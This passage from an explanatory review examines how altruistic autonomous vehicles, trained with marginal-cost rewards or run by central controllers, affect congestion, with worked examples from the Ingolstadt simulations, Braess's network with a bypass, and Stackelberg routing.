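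Self-interested AVs did not settle on the shorter road. With repeatable traffic, their trips averaged 62 to 66 seconds and human drivers' trips averaged 64 to 70 seconds. With the marginal-cost reward, AV trips averaged 57 to 59 seconds and human trips 51 to 52. The weight was very large, at β = 200, although the study also capped the effect on any one vehicle so that a single long delay could not dominate. Such a large weight would do great harm if altruistic and selfish routes conflicted, but here they did not.

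In this experiment, altruism mainly helped the AVs learn. Taking the shorter road was already in their own interest, but selfish AVs could not discover this while nine others were experimenting around them. Human drivers gained just as much when the AVs counted only the delay they caused one another and gave no weight to humans.

The same study includes a test on a map of Saint-Arnoult with 111 vehicles, 10 of them AVs, where the best routes for the system differ from the best routes for each driver. With β = 0.3, total travel time fell by 5 seconds, from 27,494 to 27,489, which is less than the variation between repeated runs with self-interested AVs. The AVs saved about 7 seconds in total, mostly on one trip, and 4 of the 10 had slower trips than before. Training lasted only 300 days, so this was hardly a fair test, but the result gives little support for the study's claim that the method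 works on a real network.

### A small weight in Ingolstadt

A year later, the Kraków group ran a much longer test. In *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,035 commuters in part of the German city of Ingolstadt, each with four possible routes. Human drivers had 300 days to settle into habits. Then 40 per cent of them switched to AVs, which trained for 10,000 days, about 27 years of commuting, while the remaining humans kept choosing routes as before. The AVs moved through traffic exactly as human drivers did, so any gain came from their choice of route.

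Only training requires a simulator that can remove vehicles. When driving, each AV chooses its route based on its origin, destination, departure time and travel times estimated using vehicles that left earlier on the same trip. The table compares travel times over a 100-day test with those before the AVs arrived.

| β | Human drivers | AVs | All traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% longer | 3.7% shorter | 0.5% shorter |
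| 0.1 | 1.1% longer | 3.8% shorter | 0.9% shorter |
| 0.2 | about 1.0% longer | about 2.5% shorter | about 0.4% shorter |

Self-interested AVs saved time partly by slowing human drivers. On a ten-minute trip, a human driver lost about 10 seconds and an AV saved about 22. With β = 0.1, the human driver lost about 6 seconds and the AV still saved about 22. Psarou and colleagues say that the AVs did slightly better too, but the difference is 0.05 percentage points, and results for AVs varied by about 0.7 points between the three repetitions. The safer conclusion is that this much altruism did not reduce the AVs' average time savings.

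That can happen because the delay an AV adds to others includes delay to other AVs. If every AV avoids delaying others, each loses a little by its own choices and gains a little from everyone else's. Proper and Tumer (2013), in *Coordinating actions in congestion problems*, found the same thing in two simpler kinds of congestion game. Participants trained on difference rewards did better on average, even by their original, selfish measure.

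Doubling the weight β from 0.1 to 0.2 gave human drivers almost no further benefit, and the AVs lost about a third of their gain. Traffic as a whole then did about as well as with purely selfish AVs, and it did worse at β = 0.5. In Provins, a French town that Psarou and colleagues also simulated, β = 0.1 again helped both groups. Raising β to 1 there almost closed the gap between AVs and human drivers but made travel slower overall.

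This is odd, because β = 1 values everyone's time equally and ought to suit the system best. Psarou and colleagues do not explain it, but one possible cause is noise in the measured delays. Removing one car from a detailed traffic simulation changes who arrives first at the next junction, and the effects spread from there. If the trips of the other 1,034 vehicles each shifted at random by about a second, the total would typically be off by around 32 seconds. At β = 0.1 that adds 3 seconds of noise to the AV's reward, which the AV can average out over many days. At β = 0.5 it adds 16 seconds, perhaps more than the difference between two good routes. The earlier study's cap on each vehicle's delay would have limited this noise, but the formula used for Ingolstadt has no cap.

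If noise is the reason, then 0.1 is the best weight for this training method but is weak evidence of how altruistic an AV should be in principle. A method that measured delays more accurately might support a higher weight. Anyone training AVs this way would have to find the right value for each city by trial and error.

### Who pays for it

The marginal-cost reward takes a lot of computation. In the Ingolstadt experiment, with 414 AVs and 10,000 training days, it required more than four million extra simulations, one for each AV on each day. Psarou and colleagues therefore tried giving the reward only to the AVs whose route choices most affected total travel time, leaving the rest self-interested. To identify these AVs, they simulated 800,000 days with varied combinations of routes, calculated the average total travel time for each route an AV could take, and ranked the AVs by how much those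 averages differed. All the altruistic AVs had β = 0.1. AV figures below are reductions in travel time unless marked otherwise.

| AVs with the altruistic reward | Human drivers | Altruistic AVs | Self-interested AVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.66% longer | – | 3.74% |
| Random 10% | 1.60% longer | 3.45% | 3.78% |
| Most influential 10% | 1.50% longer | 0.18% longer | 4.21% |
| Most influential 40% | 1.25% longer | 3.30% | 4.10% |
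| Most influential 50% | 1.17% longer | 3.51% | 4.05% |
| All | 1.06% longer | 3.79% | – |

Rewarding only the most influential 40 per cent of AVs kept about two-thirds of the benefit to human drivers. It needed about 2.5 million extra simulations, including the 800,000 days used for the ranking, which is 40 per cent fewer than rewarding every AV. The benefit shrinks gradually as fewer AVs take part, so a fleet can do some good without every owner's agreement. Proper and Tumer found a similar gradual decline when some participants in their games went back to selfish rewards.

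When only the most influential tenth were altruistic, though, those 41 or so AVs had slightly longer trips than before they became AVs, while the others saved more than 4 per cent. Altruism may not explain the whole gap, because the most influential vehicles may differ from the rest in other ways, such as travelling through the busiest junctions and having no good alternative route. Psarou and colleagues do not report how the same vehicles fared when every AV was selfish.

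The random tenth is a better guide to how much time an AV loses by being altruistic, because chance alone decided which AVs were in it. Those AVs saved 0.3 percentage points less than the selfish ones, or about 2 seconds on a ten-minute trip, which most passengers would not notice. The owner of one of the 41 influential cars might well notice that the neighbours' AVs had become faster and theirs had not. Some owners could be in the same position when every AV is altruistic, even though the average saving is then 3.79 per cent.

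## When altruistic route choice helps and when it makes traffic worse

The marginal-cost reward measures the delay an AV causes by comparing traffic with and without that AV, assuming all other drivers keep their routes. But real drivers change routes when a road empties. On some networks their response cancels the benefit of an altruist's detour, and on others it makes total travel time longer than if every driver had been self-interested. Most theory assumes AVs that give full weight to others (β = 1) and so take the route with the lowest marginal social cost.

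### Parallel roads

Altruists reduce congestion on Pigou's two roads. When they make up less than half the traffic, they all take the wide road because it has the lower marginal social cost, just as a planner's fleet would. If 20 per cent of drivers are altruists, the average trip takes 0.2 × 1 + 0.8² = 0.84 hours, or about 50 minutes, instead of an hour. The altruists' trips still take an hour, but everyone else's take 48 minutes.

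In Pigou's example, that gap grows with the number of altruists until they make up half the traffic, which is just enough to reach the system optimum. At that point, the altruists take 60 minutes and the others take 30. Any further altruists use both roads, which brings the altruists' average down towards 45 minutes. *Modeling and Analysis of Heterogeneous Traffic Networks with Anarchists and Socialist Traffic* (2019) describes the same rise and fall on two-road networks and calls the gap the price of good behaviour.

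Altruists can save more time when jams reduce the number of vehicles a road can carry. *Altruistic Autonomy* (Bıyık, Lazar and colleagues, 2018) models parallel roads on which traffic moves at full speed until the road is full. Beyond that point the road jams, trips take longer and fewer vehicles get through per hour. Altruistic passengers in this model accept a trip up to κ times as long as the quickest one available, perhaps in return for a cheaper ride, and a planner looks for the best routing within those limits.

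Bıyık and colleagues give an example with three routes from Beverly Hills to the San Fernando Valley. Without traffic, Coldwater Canyon takes 25 minutes, the 405 freeway 30 and Laurel Canyon 35. Suppose the human drivers would exactly fill Coldwater Canyon and the AVs would exactly fill the 405. If AV passengers accept a trip 20 per cent longer than the quickest, the AVs can take the 405 and all the traffic moves freely. Self-interested AVs would join Coldwater Canyon until it was no faster than the 405. But Coldwater Canyon only slows to 30 minutes if it jams, and it then carries fewer vehicles. The 405 doesn't have room for the rest, so it jams too, and delays grow until some drivers take Laurel Canyon. Every trip then takes 35 minutes, so altruism saves the AV passengers 5 minutes and the human drivers 10. The researchers point out that because the third road could be any length, the improvement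 has no upper limit, even if altruists accept only a slightly longer trip.

They also simulated two residential roads, 1.3 and 3.1 kilometres long, which take about 90 and 226 seconds without traffic. The demand was 2,160 vehicles an hour, half of them AVs, and the AVs kept half the headway of human drivers. Dividing their simulated totals by the number of vehicles gives these average trips:

| Routing | Average trip (seconds) |
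|---|---|
| Self-interested, both roads jammed | 495 |
| Self-interested, long road flowing freely | 226 |
| Some AVs accept a trip up to 2.5 times the quickest | 114 |

The fourfold reduction that Bıyık and colleagues report compares the bottom row with the top one. About half of that improvement requires no altruism, because self-interested drivers could also settle in the pattern in the middle row. Altruism then halves the average again. For this, about 28 per cent of the AVs take the long road and spend 226 seconds on a trip that would take 90 seconds on the short one.

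With four roads and three-quarters of the traffic automated, altruism mattered less. The best self-interested routing averaged 125 seconds. When AVs accepted a 25 per cent longer trip, the average fell to about 107 seconds, and when they accepted a 50 per cent longer trip, it fell to 104. The model also does not cover how to move traffic from a jam to one of the better patterns. Lazar and colleagues' learned controller later addressed this problem by clearing the queues first.

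### When other drivers fill the gap

Parallel roads give drivers few ways to respond to an altruist. The network devised by Dietrich Braess gives them more. Drivers travel from a start to a finish through junction A, junction B or both, and the time on each road depends on its traffic, f:

| Road | Travel time (minutes) | Marginal social cost (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Start to A | 10f | 20f |
| A to finish | f + 50 | 2f + 50 |
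| Start to B | f + 50 | 2f + 50 |
| B to finish | 10f | 20f |
| A to B (connecting road) | f + 10 | 2f + 10 |

Six units of traffic make the trip, where a unit might be 1,000 vehicles. Without the connecting road, three units go through A and three through B, and every trip takes 30 + 53 = 83 minutes. The connecting road lets drivers zigzag from the start to A, across to B and on to the finish. This route takes only 70 minutes at first, so drivers switch to it until each of the three routes has two units. The roads from the start to A and from B to the finish then carry four units each and, at 10 minutes per unit, take 40 minutes. Every trip now takes 92 minutes (40 + 52 through A or B alone, 40 + 12 + 40 on the zigzag), nine more than before the connecting road opened.

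Suppose the network also has a bypass from start to finish that always takes 120 minutes. No self-interested driver uses it. An altruist compares marginal social costs, which are 80 + 54 = 134 minutes through A or B alone, 174 on the zigzag and 120 on the bypass. The altruist therefore takes the bypass, adding 28 minutes to its own trip and expecting other drivers to save more than that in total.

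Suppose 0.1 units of traffic, or 100 vehicles, are altruists. If they left the routes through A and B and nobody else moved, total travel time would fall from 552 to about 550.7 (in thousands of minutes). But their departure frees some space on the 10f roads. The zigzag uses both of those roads, so it becomes about half a minute faster than the other routes, and drivers switch to it. When traffic settles again, the zigzag carries 2.07 units instead of 2, and each 10f road carries 3.98 instead of 4. The remaining drivers take 91.76 minutes, and the total is

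5.9 × 91.76 + 0.1 × 120 ≈ 553.4

Each self-interested driver has gained 14 seconds and each altruist has lost 28 minutes, so travel time has gone up overall.

Once the other drivers have re-routed, each departing vehicle reduces total travel time by only about 106 minutes, 92 of its own and 14 of other people's. The figure of 134 minutes is wrong because it assumes that nobody re-routes. A small group of altruists therefore reduces total travel time by using a bypass that takes less than 106 minutes, but increases it by using one that takes between 106 and 134.

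Adding more altruists makes the problem worse at first:

| Altruists | Self-interested trip (minutes) | Altruists' average trip (minutes) | Total travel time (thousands of minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.0 | – | 552 |
| 10% | 90.6 | 120 | 561 |
| 20% | 89.1 | 120 | 572 |
| 40% | 85.6 | 120 | 596 |
| 60% | 80.4 | 100.6 | 555 |
| 80% | 77.0 | 89.5 | 522 |
| 100% | – | 83 | 498 |

Total travel time peaks when about 39 per cent of drivers are altruists, at which point all the self-interested drivers have moved to the zigzag. With more altruists than that, too few self-interested drivers remain to refill the 10f roads, and altruists start to return from the bypass. Total travel time drops below its original level once altruists make up about 62 per cent of traffic. If everyone is altruistic, no one uses the connecting road or the bypass, and every trip takes 83 minutes again.

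Without the bypass, altruists would do no harm here. They would avoid the connecting road, but self-interested drivers would take their places on it, and the total would stay at 552 until altruists made up more than two-thirds of traffic.

### Which networks are safe

Yi and Wei give conditions under which altruistic route choice helps and conditions under which it makes traffic worse, when travel time on every road has the form kfⁿ + b. Here f is the traffic flow on the road, b is the travel time when the road is empty, and k determines how much traffic adds to that time. The exponent n is the same for all roads.

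Altruists cannot increase total travel time if no route ends up with more self-interested drivers than it had when everyone was self-interested. In that case, the altruists could recreate the old traffic pattern by making up the difference on each route, so they would choose another pattern only if it lowered the total. The condition always holds on parallel roads. It also always holds where sets of parallel roads are joined end to end, so that every driver passes the same junctions and chooses only which road to take to the next one. It fails in the bypass example because the zigzag route gains self-interested drivers.

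Altruists have no effect if all routes take the same time when empty. The marginal social cost of a road is (n + 1)kfⁿ + b, so an altruist counts the delay from traffic n + 1 times and the empty-road time once. If the empty-road time is the same on every route, this weighting doesn't change which route is best, so altruists choose the same routes as self-interested drivers. Self-interested traffic is already at the system optimum in this case, so altruists could not improve it.

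To show how altruism can make traffic worse, Yi and Wei consider a small number of altruists who all prefer one previously unused route, on roads where travel time rises linearly with traffic. Total travel time increases if each altruist spends more extra time than other drivers save as a result, after re-routing. In the bypass example, each altruist spends 28 extra minutes and saves other drivers about 14.

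A small change to one road can determine whether altruistic AVs reduce or increase total travel time. Yi and Wei simulated a version of Braess's network with a direct road from start to finish. When the travel time on that road was 7f + 11, total travel time fell overall as the AV share rose. When it was f + 18.3, the total rose until AVs made up about 5 per cent of traffic. A city could apply their test for harm before altruistic AVs arrived, but it would need good estimates of how travel time on each road depends on traffic. Putting one controller in charge of the AVs would not necessarily avoid the harm, because Yi and Wei prove that a controller that takes human drivers' routes as given reaches the same equilibrium.

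*Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Hill and Brown, 2024) extends the guarantee to a larger class of networks. A series-parallel network is built by repeatedly joining smaller networks end to end or side by side. A network with Braess's connecting road cannot be built this way. On a series-parallel network, turning self-interested drivers into altruists never increases total travel time, provided that everyone can use every route and combine the roads freely. The second condition matters because restrictions such as banned turns can recreate Braess's paradox on a network that otherwise looks safe.

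The condition on access matters even with three parallel roads. In another of their examples, one road always takes 2 hours, one always takes 1 hour, and a third takes x hours when it carries x units of traffic. One unit of drivers can use all three roads, but the other unit, which will become altruistic, cannot use the 1-hour road. If everyone is self-interested, the unrestricted unit takes the 1-hour road and the restricted unit takes the x-hour road, so every trip lasts an hour.

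An altruist sees a marginal social cost of 2 hours on the x road, the same as the time on the slow road. All the altruists may therefore move to the slow road, and the self-interested drivers may take their places on the x road. The self-interested drivers' trips still take an hour, but each altruist's trip takes an hour longer, so total travel time rises by half. A real AV fleet could face such limits if its software worked only on certain roads.

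Hill and Brown (2023), in *The Tradeoff Between Altruism and Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, calculate how bad this can get on series-parallel networks when AVs can reach only some routes. Total travel time is at most

1 + β × d × AV share

times what it would be if everyone were self-interested. Here d is the highest power of traffic in the travel-time formulas, and β is the weight on the delay an AV adds to others. With linear travel times and full altruism, a 10 per cent AV share can make the total at most 10 per cent longer. With d = 4, as in a formula that planners commonly use, a 50 per cent share could triple it. Networks that reach the bound exist for every AV share up to one half.

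*Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2020) finds that altruism can do the most harm when altruists and self-interested drivers are equal in number, and that this harm can exceed the greatest loss from self-interest. With linear travel times, partial altruism can raise total travel time by 50 per cent, whereas self-interested traffic takes at most a third longer than the optimum.

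Hill and Brown respond by lowering the weight, β. A small β limits the harm while AVs share the road with human drivers, but leaves some congestion if every vehicle becomes an AV. They choose the β that makes the worst case the same for a half-automated road as for a fully automated one. For linear travel times, β is about 0.29 and the worst case is 14 per cent. For d = 4, β is about 0.22 and the worst case is 43 per cent. The table compares these figures with the worst cases under full altruism and under none. Harm on a half-automated road is measured relative to self-interested traffic, and congestion on a fully automated road is measured relative to the optimum.

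| Highest power, d | Balanced β | Worst case on either road at that β | Half-automated road, β = 1 | Fully automated road, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 14% | 50% | 33% |
| 4 | 0.22 | 43% | 200% | 115% |

These weights are slightly above the 0.1 that worked best in Ingolstadt. Psarou and colleagues found that value by trial and error in that one city, whereas the balanced β guards against the worst possible network.

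### Why no rule works everywhere

An AV that compares marginal social costs needs to know only how each road's delay depends on its own traffic, not how the roads fit together. *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?* (Brown and Marden, 2019) proves that when drivers' sensitivity to tolls varies enough, any toll rule that uses only this information and reduces congestion on one network must increase it on another. The result is relevant to altruistic AVs because a driver who responds fully to a toll equal to the delay they cause behaves like an altruist, while one who ignores the toll behaves like a self-interested driver.

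Their theorem covers every toll that depends only on a road's own travel-time formula and traffic. If drivers differ enough in how they respond, any such toll that reduces the worst-case inefficiency across all networks must increase total travel time on at least one of them. The proof first uses very simple networks to show that a toll that never does harm must have the form

κ₁t(f) + κ₂f t'(f)

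where κ₁ and κ₂ are fixed numbers. If κ₂ is zero, the toll is proportional to travel time and nobody changes route. If κ₂ is positive, Brown and Marden construct a Braess network with a bypass on which the toll makes traffic worse.

In the simplest example, two units of self-interested traffic already follow the optimal routes, with a total travel time of 4. When half the drivers respond to the toll, they can end up on the bypass while the rest take the zigzag, and the total rises to 5. The original pattern could also persist, because the responsive drivers are indifferent between their old routes and the bypass. The proof changes the travel times slightly so that the harm does not depend on this tie.

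On parallel roads that everyone can use, tolls proportional to the delay a driver causes others won't make traffic worse as long as no driver gives that delay more than full weight. This guarantee doesn't cover AVs with β above 1, because they may avoid a busy road even when using it would be best for everyone.

### How common the harmful cases are

These theorems show that harmful networks exist, but not how many real cities resemble them. Braess's paradox occurs only under particular conditions. In the network above, the connecting road lengthens trips only when traffic is between about 2.6 and 8.9 units. It shortens trips when traffic is lighter, and nobody uses it when traffic is heavier. *Hierarchical Traffic Networks* (Moreira and Zverovich, 2026) reviews earlier work that also found the paradox only at intermediate levels of demand.

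They also argue that the way countries organise their roads makes the paradox less likely. In Braess's network, some roads are very quick when empty but clog easily, while others are slow but barely affected by traffic. In a hierarchy of motorways, main roads and local streets, the fastest roads usually have the most capacity too. Moreira and Zverovich prove that the paradox cannot occur in Braess's layout if travel time on an empty road and sensitivity to traffic grow by the same factor from each class of road to the next.

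Moreira and Zverovich drew road classes and scaling factors at random and estimated that the probability of Braess's paradox was generally very low. In one case with ten classes, where each class took 10 per cent longer to drive than the one above, the paradox could occur in at most 1.1 per cent of the possible combinations. However, the estimates depend on the distributions they chose, and all concern a network with five roads, whereas a city has many places where the paradox could occur. Moreira and Zverovich cite a 2006 proof by Valiant and Roughgarden that large random networks are likely to contain a set of roads whose removal would speed up traffic at some level of demand.

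Some evidence comes from more realistic settings. According to a 1970 account, major road investments in Stuttgart's city centre did not improve traffic as expected until the city closed a cross-street. Moreira and Zverovich describe this account as consistent with the paradox. *The Braess's Paradox in Dynamic Traffic* (Zhuang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) simulated individual vehicles on a small grid with stop signs at every junction. Adding a path did not increase the flow out of the network, and reduced it when the path was especially attractive.

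None of this work measures how often altruistic AVs would make traffic worse. For that to happen, there must also be a long detour that the AVs are willing to take, and other drivers must quickly fill the space they leave. In the bypass example with 100 altruists, drivers switch to the zigzag to save about half a minute. If they ignored such a small difference, the altruists would reduce total travel time as intended. With 600 altruists, the difference would be 2.7 minutes before anyone switched, and more drivers would notice it, especially with a navigation app.

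Tests on maps of real places are more encouraging. *The Penetration Rate Effect of Connected and Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (Houshmand, Wollenstein-Betech and Cassandras, 2019) used traffic data from part of the Eastern Massachusetts road network and let human drivers re-route in response to a centrally controlled fleet. Even a small fleet shortened trips for both groups. The fleet minimised only its own total travel time, so the result is weaker evidence about fully altruistic AVs, which would also accept detours that mainly help other people. The learned routing in Ingolstadt and Provins also reduced total travel time when the weight on others was small. Harmful networks are therefore probably uncommon, but a manufacturer cannot rule them out by testing its AVs in a few cities, because a rule that helps in those cities can still do harm in another.

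## What is lost without a central controller

If altruistic AVs acting separately can make traffic worse on some networks, having a single controller decide for all of them might help. How much it helps depends on what the AVs control. An AV that sets its own speed mainly lacks information about the road ahead, which a roadside sensor could supply. An AV that chooses its own route, even if it knows every travel time on the network, lacks a controller's ability to fix many vehicles' routes before other drivers respond.

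### The same merge with and without a controller

In Cui and colleagues' simulated merge, outflow was 1,804 vehicles an hour with AVs under central control, 1,797 with AVs using the best local policy, and 1,558 when humans drove every car. The difference between the two AV fleets is not statistically significant. Taken alone, this result suggests that a merge loses no outflow without a central controller.

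However, the two fleets had different information. The controller received five numbers from every AV: the AV's own speed, the speeds of its neighbours and the gaps to them. Each local AV had only its own five numbers, plus its distance from the junction, details of the next car due to merge, and the average speed of traffic ahead. To test how much these additions helped, Cui and colleagues trained local AVs with different combinations of them. All these AVs gave a weight of 0.1 to overall traffic speed and received the exit bonus.

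| Control | Observations beyond the five basic numbers | Outflow (vehicles per hour) | Gain over human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | none | 1,611 | 53 |
| Local | merging car | 1,601 | 43 |
| Local | distance to junction | 1,663 | 105 |
| Local | merging car, speed of traffic ahead | 1,667 | 108 |
| Local | distance, merging car | 1,675 | 117 |
| Local | distance, speed of traffic ahead | 1,686 | 128 |
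| Local | all of these | 1,791 | 233 |
| Central | none | 1,804 | 246 |

With only the basic numbers, local AVs achieved about a fifth of the controller's gain. They also let fewer vehicles onto the road (1,658 an hour) than human drivers did (1,725). The controller did far better with the same numbers because it had them from every AV at once, including those nearest the merge. The average speed of traffic ahead gives a local AV much the same information. The comparison is inexact because the controller's reward was outflow, while the local AVs had a mixed reward.

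No single addition explains the local AVs' recovery. Adding the speed of traffic ahead raises outflow by 23 vehicles an hour if the AV has its distance from the junction, and by 116 if it has the merging car's details as well. The three may be useful mainly in combination, because an AV has to judge where the junction is, whether a car is about to join and how much room there is ahead. But each row is the best of only three training runs, so the smaller differences could be luck. Training also became less stable when it included the speed of traffic ahead, probably because that speed changes as the AVs learn to drive better.

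### What an AV can detect for itself

Some of these additions are beyond the range of an AV's own sensors. In *Learning a Robust Multiagent Driving Policy for Traffic Congestion Reduction*, Zhang and colleagues note that infrastructure might supply the information about merging cars. This is much simpler than central control, because a roadside unit can broadcast the same message to every vehicle without working out what each should do. If the broadcast fails, the AV can fall back on its own sensors.

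Zhang and colleagues also tested roads with two ramps between 200 and 800 metres apart. When the ramps were 200 metres apart, the gain over human traffic shrank, because the jam that mattered was at the second ramp and the AVs approaching the first could not detect it. An AV needs time to slow gently. At 58 km/h, it covers 200 metres in about 12 seconds and 800 metres in 50. If it can observe traffic only as far as the next junction, that is all the warning it gets of a jam at the second ramp. A stop-and-go wave moving backwards from the second ramp at 16 km/h covers the 200 metres to the first in 45 seconds.

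A central controller could warn the AVs upstream if it had data from beyond the first ramp. It may lack that data if AVs are its only source. With 2,000 vehicles an hour, a 10 per cent AV share and free-flowing traffic at 58 km/h, AVs are almost 290 metres apart on average. A 200-metre stretch would then contain no AV about a third of the time, even if the AVs were evenly spaced.

Some designs put several controllers along the road. *Decentralized Traffic Flow Optimization Through Intrinsic Motivation* (2025) describes an earlier system in which each controller observes one area and tells the AVs in its own region what headway to keep and which lane to use. The observed areas overlap, but the controlled regions do not. On the road with two ramps, a controller for the first could therefore take account of a queue at the second. This system needs equipment along the whole road. The paper instead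 proposes AVs that exchange no messages and drive despite considerable uncertainty about the traffic around them.

More information does not always help, and its value seems to depend on how many AVs are present. Vinitsky and colleagues tested three sets of observations in their model of the Bay Bridge bottleneck. The smallest contained the number of vehicles in the bottleneck and a few facts about the AV and the vehicle ahead. A larger set added average speeds on three stretches of road, and the largest also covered the nearest vehicles in every lane. The table gives outflow, in vehicles per hour, for an inflow of 3,500.

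| AV share | Smallest set | With average speeds | With average speeds and vehicles in every lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,803 | 1,813 | 1,817 |
| 10% | 1,829 | 1,863 | 1,888 |
| 20% | 1,811 | 1,897 | 1,980 |
| 40% | 1,878 | 1,910 | 2,034 |

At a 5 per cent share, the three sets are nearly equal. At 40 per cent, 156 more vehicles an hour get through with the largest set than with the smallest. A likely reason is the number of human drivers behind each AV. Vinitsky and colleagues give the example of a bottleneck that jams when it holds more than 11 vehicles. If one vehicle in ten is an AV, each AV leads in a group of about ten, and the next group has to wait until the first is nearly through. If one in five is an AV, the groups have about five vehicles, and two groups can go through together.

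A central controller faces the same limit, since it cannot divide the human drivers queued behind an AV. With few AVs on the road, better information or coordination would help it little. A traffic light can do better in these conditions because it can let vehicles through two at a time.

All three sets include a count of vehicles in the bottleneck, which an AV cannot make on its own. Vinitsky and colleagues also limited how far the AVs could detect other vehicles, to 140 metres and then to 20. Policies trained on varied shares of AVs did almost as well as before, which suggests that they relied more on the road-wide data than on the AVs' own sensors. Still, AVs trained with radar alone did only slightly worse, so the road-wide data helps but is not essential.

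### Training together and driving apart

AVs that act alone on the road can learn from central information during training. Cui and colleagues trained local AVs with a reward based partly on the average speed of all vehicles, which only the simulator can measure. The AVs do not need this reward after training.

Central information can also correct a problem that arises when AVs learn at the same time. Suppose the two AVs at the bottleneck in the earlier example always receive the same reward: 2 if one of them goes, 1 if both go and 0 if neither does. Early in training, the other AV might go half the time, so going earns an average of 1.5 and waiting earns 1. Later, the other AV might go nine times in ten, so going earns 1.1 and waiting earns 1.8. An algorithm that still learns from its early records will favour going, even though waiting now earns more.

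A central critic, which estimates future reward during training, avoids this if it also receives the other AV's action. It can then learn the reward in each case (2, 1 or 0), and these values stay correct even if the other AV's behaviour changes. Vinitsky and colleagues did not use a central critic. Training went smoothly when 10 per cent of vehicles were AVs but became very unstable at 40 per cent. They trained 35 copies of each policy and kept the best. They suggest that a central critic might help, and say that without one it is unclear how close their policies came to the best possible at high AV shares.

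Central training cannot tell an AV on the road what is happening out of its sight, or which of two AVs in identical positions should go first. Communication between vehicles can do both. Wei, Liu and colleagues, in *Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Control with Proximal Policy Optimization*, compared three arrangements on the same simulated ring road:

- each AV used only its own speed and headway;
- each AV also received the speeds and headways of the nearest AVs ahead and behind;
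- one policy received data from all the AVs and set all their speeds.

Both arrangements with shared data earned more reward than the one without at AV shares of 10, 20 and 30 per cent. The central policy generally did best. At 30 per cent, AVs that shared data only with their neighbours came close to it, and at 10 per cent all three arrangements produced similar average speeds. Sharing only with neighbours also takes far fewer messages. If nine AVs all send data to one another, each update takes 72 messages, compared with 18 if each sends data only to the AV ahead and the AV behind.

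These results need confirmation. The published settings put at least 33 vehicles on a 230-metre ring, which leaves each less than 7 metres of road, including its own length. Yet Wei and colleagues report average speeds close to 30 metres per second (108 km/h), at which no driver could keep a safe gap in that space. Either the settings or the speeds must be wrong. The study also rewarded AVs acting alone for their own speed but rewarded the central policy for the speeds of the whole fleet, so some of the improvement may come from the shared goal.

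Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the AVs with only radar might have learned to signal through their driving, for example by using a certain speed to indicate how many vehicles were in the bottleneck, but they did not establish that this happened. They also propose that AVs use radio to line up across the lanes, so that human drivers would gain nothing by changing lanes. This would address the main weakness of their policy, but they have not tested it.

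### When a controller reaches the same routes

For routing, Yi and Wei prove that a central controller and separate altruists reach the same equilibria if travel times are convex, meaning that each additional vehicle slows a road by at least as much as the one before. The travel-time formulas planners commonly use have this property.

The proof compares two conditions. Suppose the human drivers have chosen their routes and the controller wants the AV routes that minimise total travel time. Moving a small number of AVs from route p to route q changes the total, per vehicle moved, by

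marginal social cost of q − marginal social cost of p

If this is negative for any route the AVs are using, the controller can improve its plan. Therefore, at the best plan, every route with AVs on it has the lowest marginal social cost available. Each altruist follows the same rule when choosing alone. The human drivers' condition is also the same in both cases, because they only need to know how long each route takes.

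Convexity ensures that if no small change can improve a plan, no large change can either. Without it, a controller might do better than altruists choosing individually. Suppose two roads each take 10 minutes with up to 400 vehicles and 30 minutes with 450 or more. If 1,000 altruists divide equally, every trip takes 30 minutes, and no altruist can help by switching alone, because both roads remain slow. A controller could move 100 vehicles at once, leaving 400 on one road with a 10-minute trip and 600 on the other with a 30-minute trip, for an average of 22 minutes. Real roads may behave somewhat like this when a jam sets in suddenly.

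The theorem also assumes that everyone chooses routes at the same time. The controller chooses its routes as though human drivers will keep theirs, the same assumption that misleads the altruists who take a bypass. Yi and Wei note that their result concerns only the equilibrium outcome.

### A controller that commits first

Under Stackelberg routing, by contrast, the controller commits to a plan first, taking into account how self-interested human drivers will respond, as *Bridging the user equilibrium and the system optimum in static traffic assignment* (2021) explains. Its best plan is therefore guaranteed never to produce a longer total travel time than human traffic did, a guarantee that separate altruists lack.

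The proof starts with a user equilibrium among human drivers, in which x vehicles take a given route. Suppose a of them become AVs, and the controller keeps those AVs on that route and does the same on every other route.

1. If the remaining drivers also stay where they are, the route carries a + (x − a) = x vehicles, the same as before.
2. Every route therefore takes as long as it did before. No driver could shorten their trip by switching then, so none can now.
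3. The old traffic pattern is thus a user equilibrium around the fleet. If there are others, they give the same travel time on every road, a standard result when the fleet's routes are fixed and more traffic never makes a road faster. Total travel time is the same in all of them.

The controller can always copy the old routes, so its best option is at least as good as they are. This holds on any network, provided that AVs can use the same roads as before and take up no more space on them.

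In Braess's network with a 120-minute bypass, 100 separate altruists raised total travel time from 552,000 to about 553,400 minutes. A controller of the same 100 vehicles can leave them on their old routes and keep the total at 552,000. With a larger fleet, it can bring the total below that of human traffic. The table compares separate altruists with a controller. The controller's totals come from solving for the user equilibrium that drivers reach given its fleet's routes.

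| AV share | Separate altruists (thousands of minutes) | Controller's plan | Total under that plan (thousands of minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 561 | old routes | 552 |
| 20% | 572 | old routes | 552 |
| 40% | 596 | all AVs through A alone | 539 |
| 60% | 555 | all AVs through A alone | 524 |

At a 40 per cent share, sending 2,400 AVs through A alone puts 400 more vehicles on that route than before. The AVs keep the road from the start to A busy, which makes the zigzag less attractive to human drivers. Traffic falls from 2,000 vehicles to about 1,630 on the zigzag, and from 4,000 to 3,600 on the road from B to the finish. Human drivers' trips shorten from 92 to 88 minutes. The AVs' trips take 92.7 minutes, far less than the two hours that altruists acting separately spend on the bypass.

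The controller has to keep to this plan even when a change looks beneficial. If the human drivers stayed on their routes, moving one AV from A to the bypass would reduce total travel time by about 15 minutes. A controller that planned each day's routes around the previous day's traffic would make that move, other drivers would fill the space it left, and the result would gradually approach that of altruistic AVs choosing their routes separately. Central control prevents this only if the controller also plans for how drivers will respond.

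Avoiding harm does not require a controller either. AVs that kept their old routes would have the same guarantee against harm, though they would never reduce congestion. On the networks that Hill and Brown proved safe, altruistic AVs acting separately do not need that protection.

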